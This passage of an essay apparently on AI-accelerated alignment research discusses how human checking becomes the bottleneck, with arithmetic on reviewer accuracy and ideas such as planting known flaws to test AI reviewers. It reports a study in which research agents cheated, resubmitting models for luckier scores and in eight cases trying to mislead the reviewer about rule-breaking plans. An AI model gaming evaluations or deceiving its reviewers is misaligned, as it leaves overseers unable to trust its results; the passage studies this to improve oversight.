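If models do come to supply this knowledge, specialists' advantage will shrink most where the knowledge is already written down in a form others can use. For example, the mathematics of sparse coding was in published papers, where an agent looking for ways to separate overlapping signals could have found it. Specialists will keep more of their advantage where the knowledge comes from practice, such as noticing that volunteers in an experiment have misunderstood the question, and they should also keep an advantage in collecting data that nobody has published.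 A recruiter who wanted an economist only to explain existing theory could ask a model first.

### If checking becomes scarce

Faster research produces more results to check. Suppose that in the 100-day project, agents produce so much that checking takes 50 days instead of 5. The project then takes 69 days, the speed-up falls from 4.2 to 1.4, and checking takes up 72 per cent of the researcher's time.

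Something like this seems to have started in software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint inside Anthropic, which cited Amdahl's law to explain why. People also see very little of what the company's agents do. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August. Each week, an automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for a second automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

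Research results are slower to check than code. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each needed an expert on its question with days to spend on the review. The accuracy of a check also matters more when most results are wrong. Suppose agents produce 1,000 claimed results, of which 100 are sound, and a reviewer judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. The reviewer approves 90 sound results and 90 unsound ones. For 95 per cent of the approved results to be sound, the reviewer would have to reject about 99.5 per cent of the 900 unsound results.

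AI systems might do much of this checking. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. However, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. One of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

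Cheating makes automated checking harder to rely on. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The reviewer, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, may have missed tricks it would not recognise as cheating, so 2.4 per cent is better read as a minimum.

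Alignment has a reason to keep people involved that most sciences don't. Researchers often want to know whether an AI system is trustworthy, and they can't settle that by relying on the system's own assessment, however capable it is. Instead of checking everything themselves, people could plant results with known flaws among those an AI reviewer checks and count how many it catches. If it caught all of 100, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 3 per cent of flaws of that kind. Someone still has to invent realistic flaws, which takes knowledge of the subject and of how an agent might hide a mistake.

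If people are needed to check the research, alignment would need a little expertise from many disciplines. A claim about how people judge an AI system's arguments needs a reviewer who has run experiments on people, and a claim about incentives needs an economist. These reviewers could stay in their own fields and spend a few days a year on alignment, provided they could understand what the agent had done. Chen and colleagues required their agents to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, which makes this kind of review easier.

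Statisticians, auditors and security specialists check work and systems for a living. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board called for information security skills, although few programmes train people in security for AI. Its author is unsure how long that demand will last, because models such as Mythos can now do some security work.

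Funders could find out where outside specialists help by extending Chen and colleagues' experiment to a problem such as collusion between AI agents. An economist would choose what to measure in some runs, suggest a method in others, and only review the finished work in the rest. Machine learning researchers would do the same jobs in a matching set of runs, and independent judges would assess all the results without knowing who had been involved. If economists helped only by choosing what to measure, funders should involve them before a project starts. If they helped only as reviewers, a few paid days each would achieve more than a fellowship. If they made no difference, the AI systems doing the research could probably already supply what economists know about that problem.
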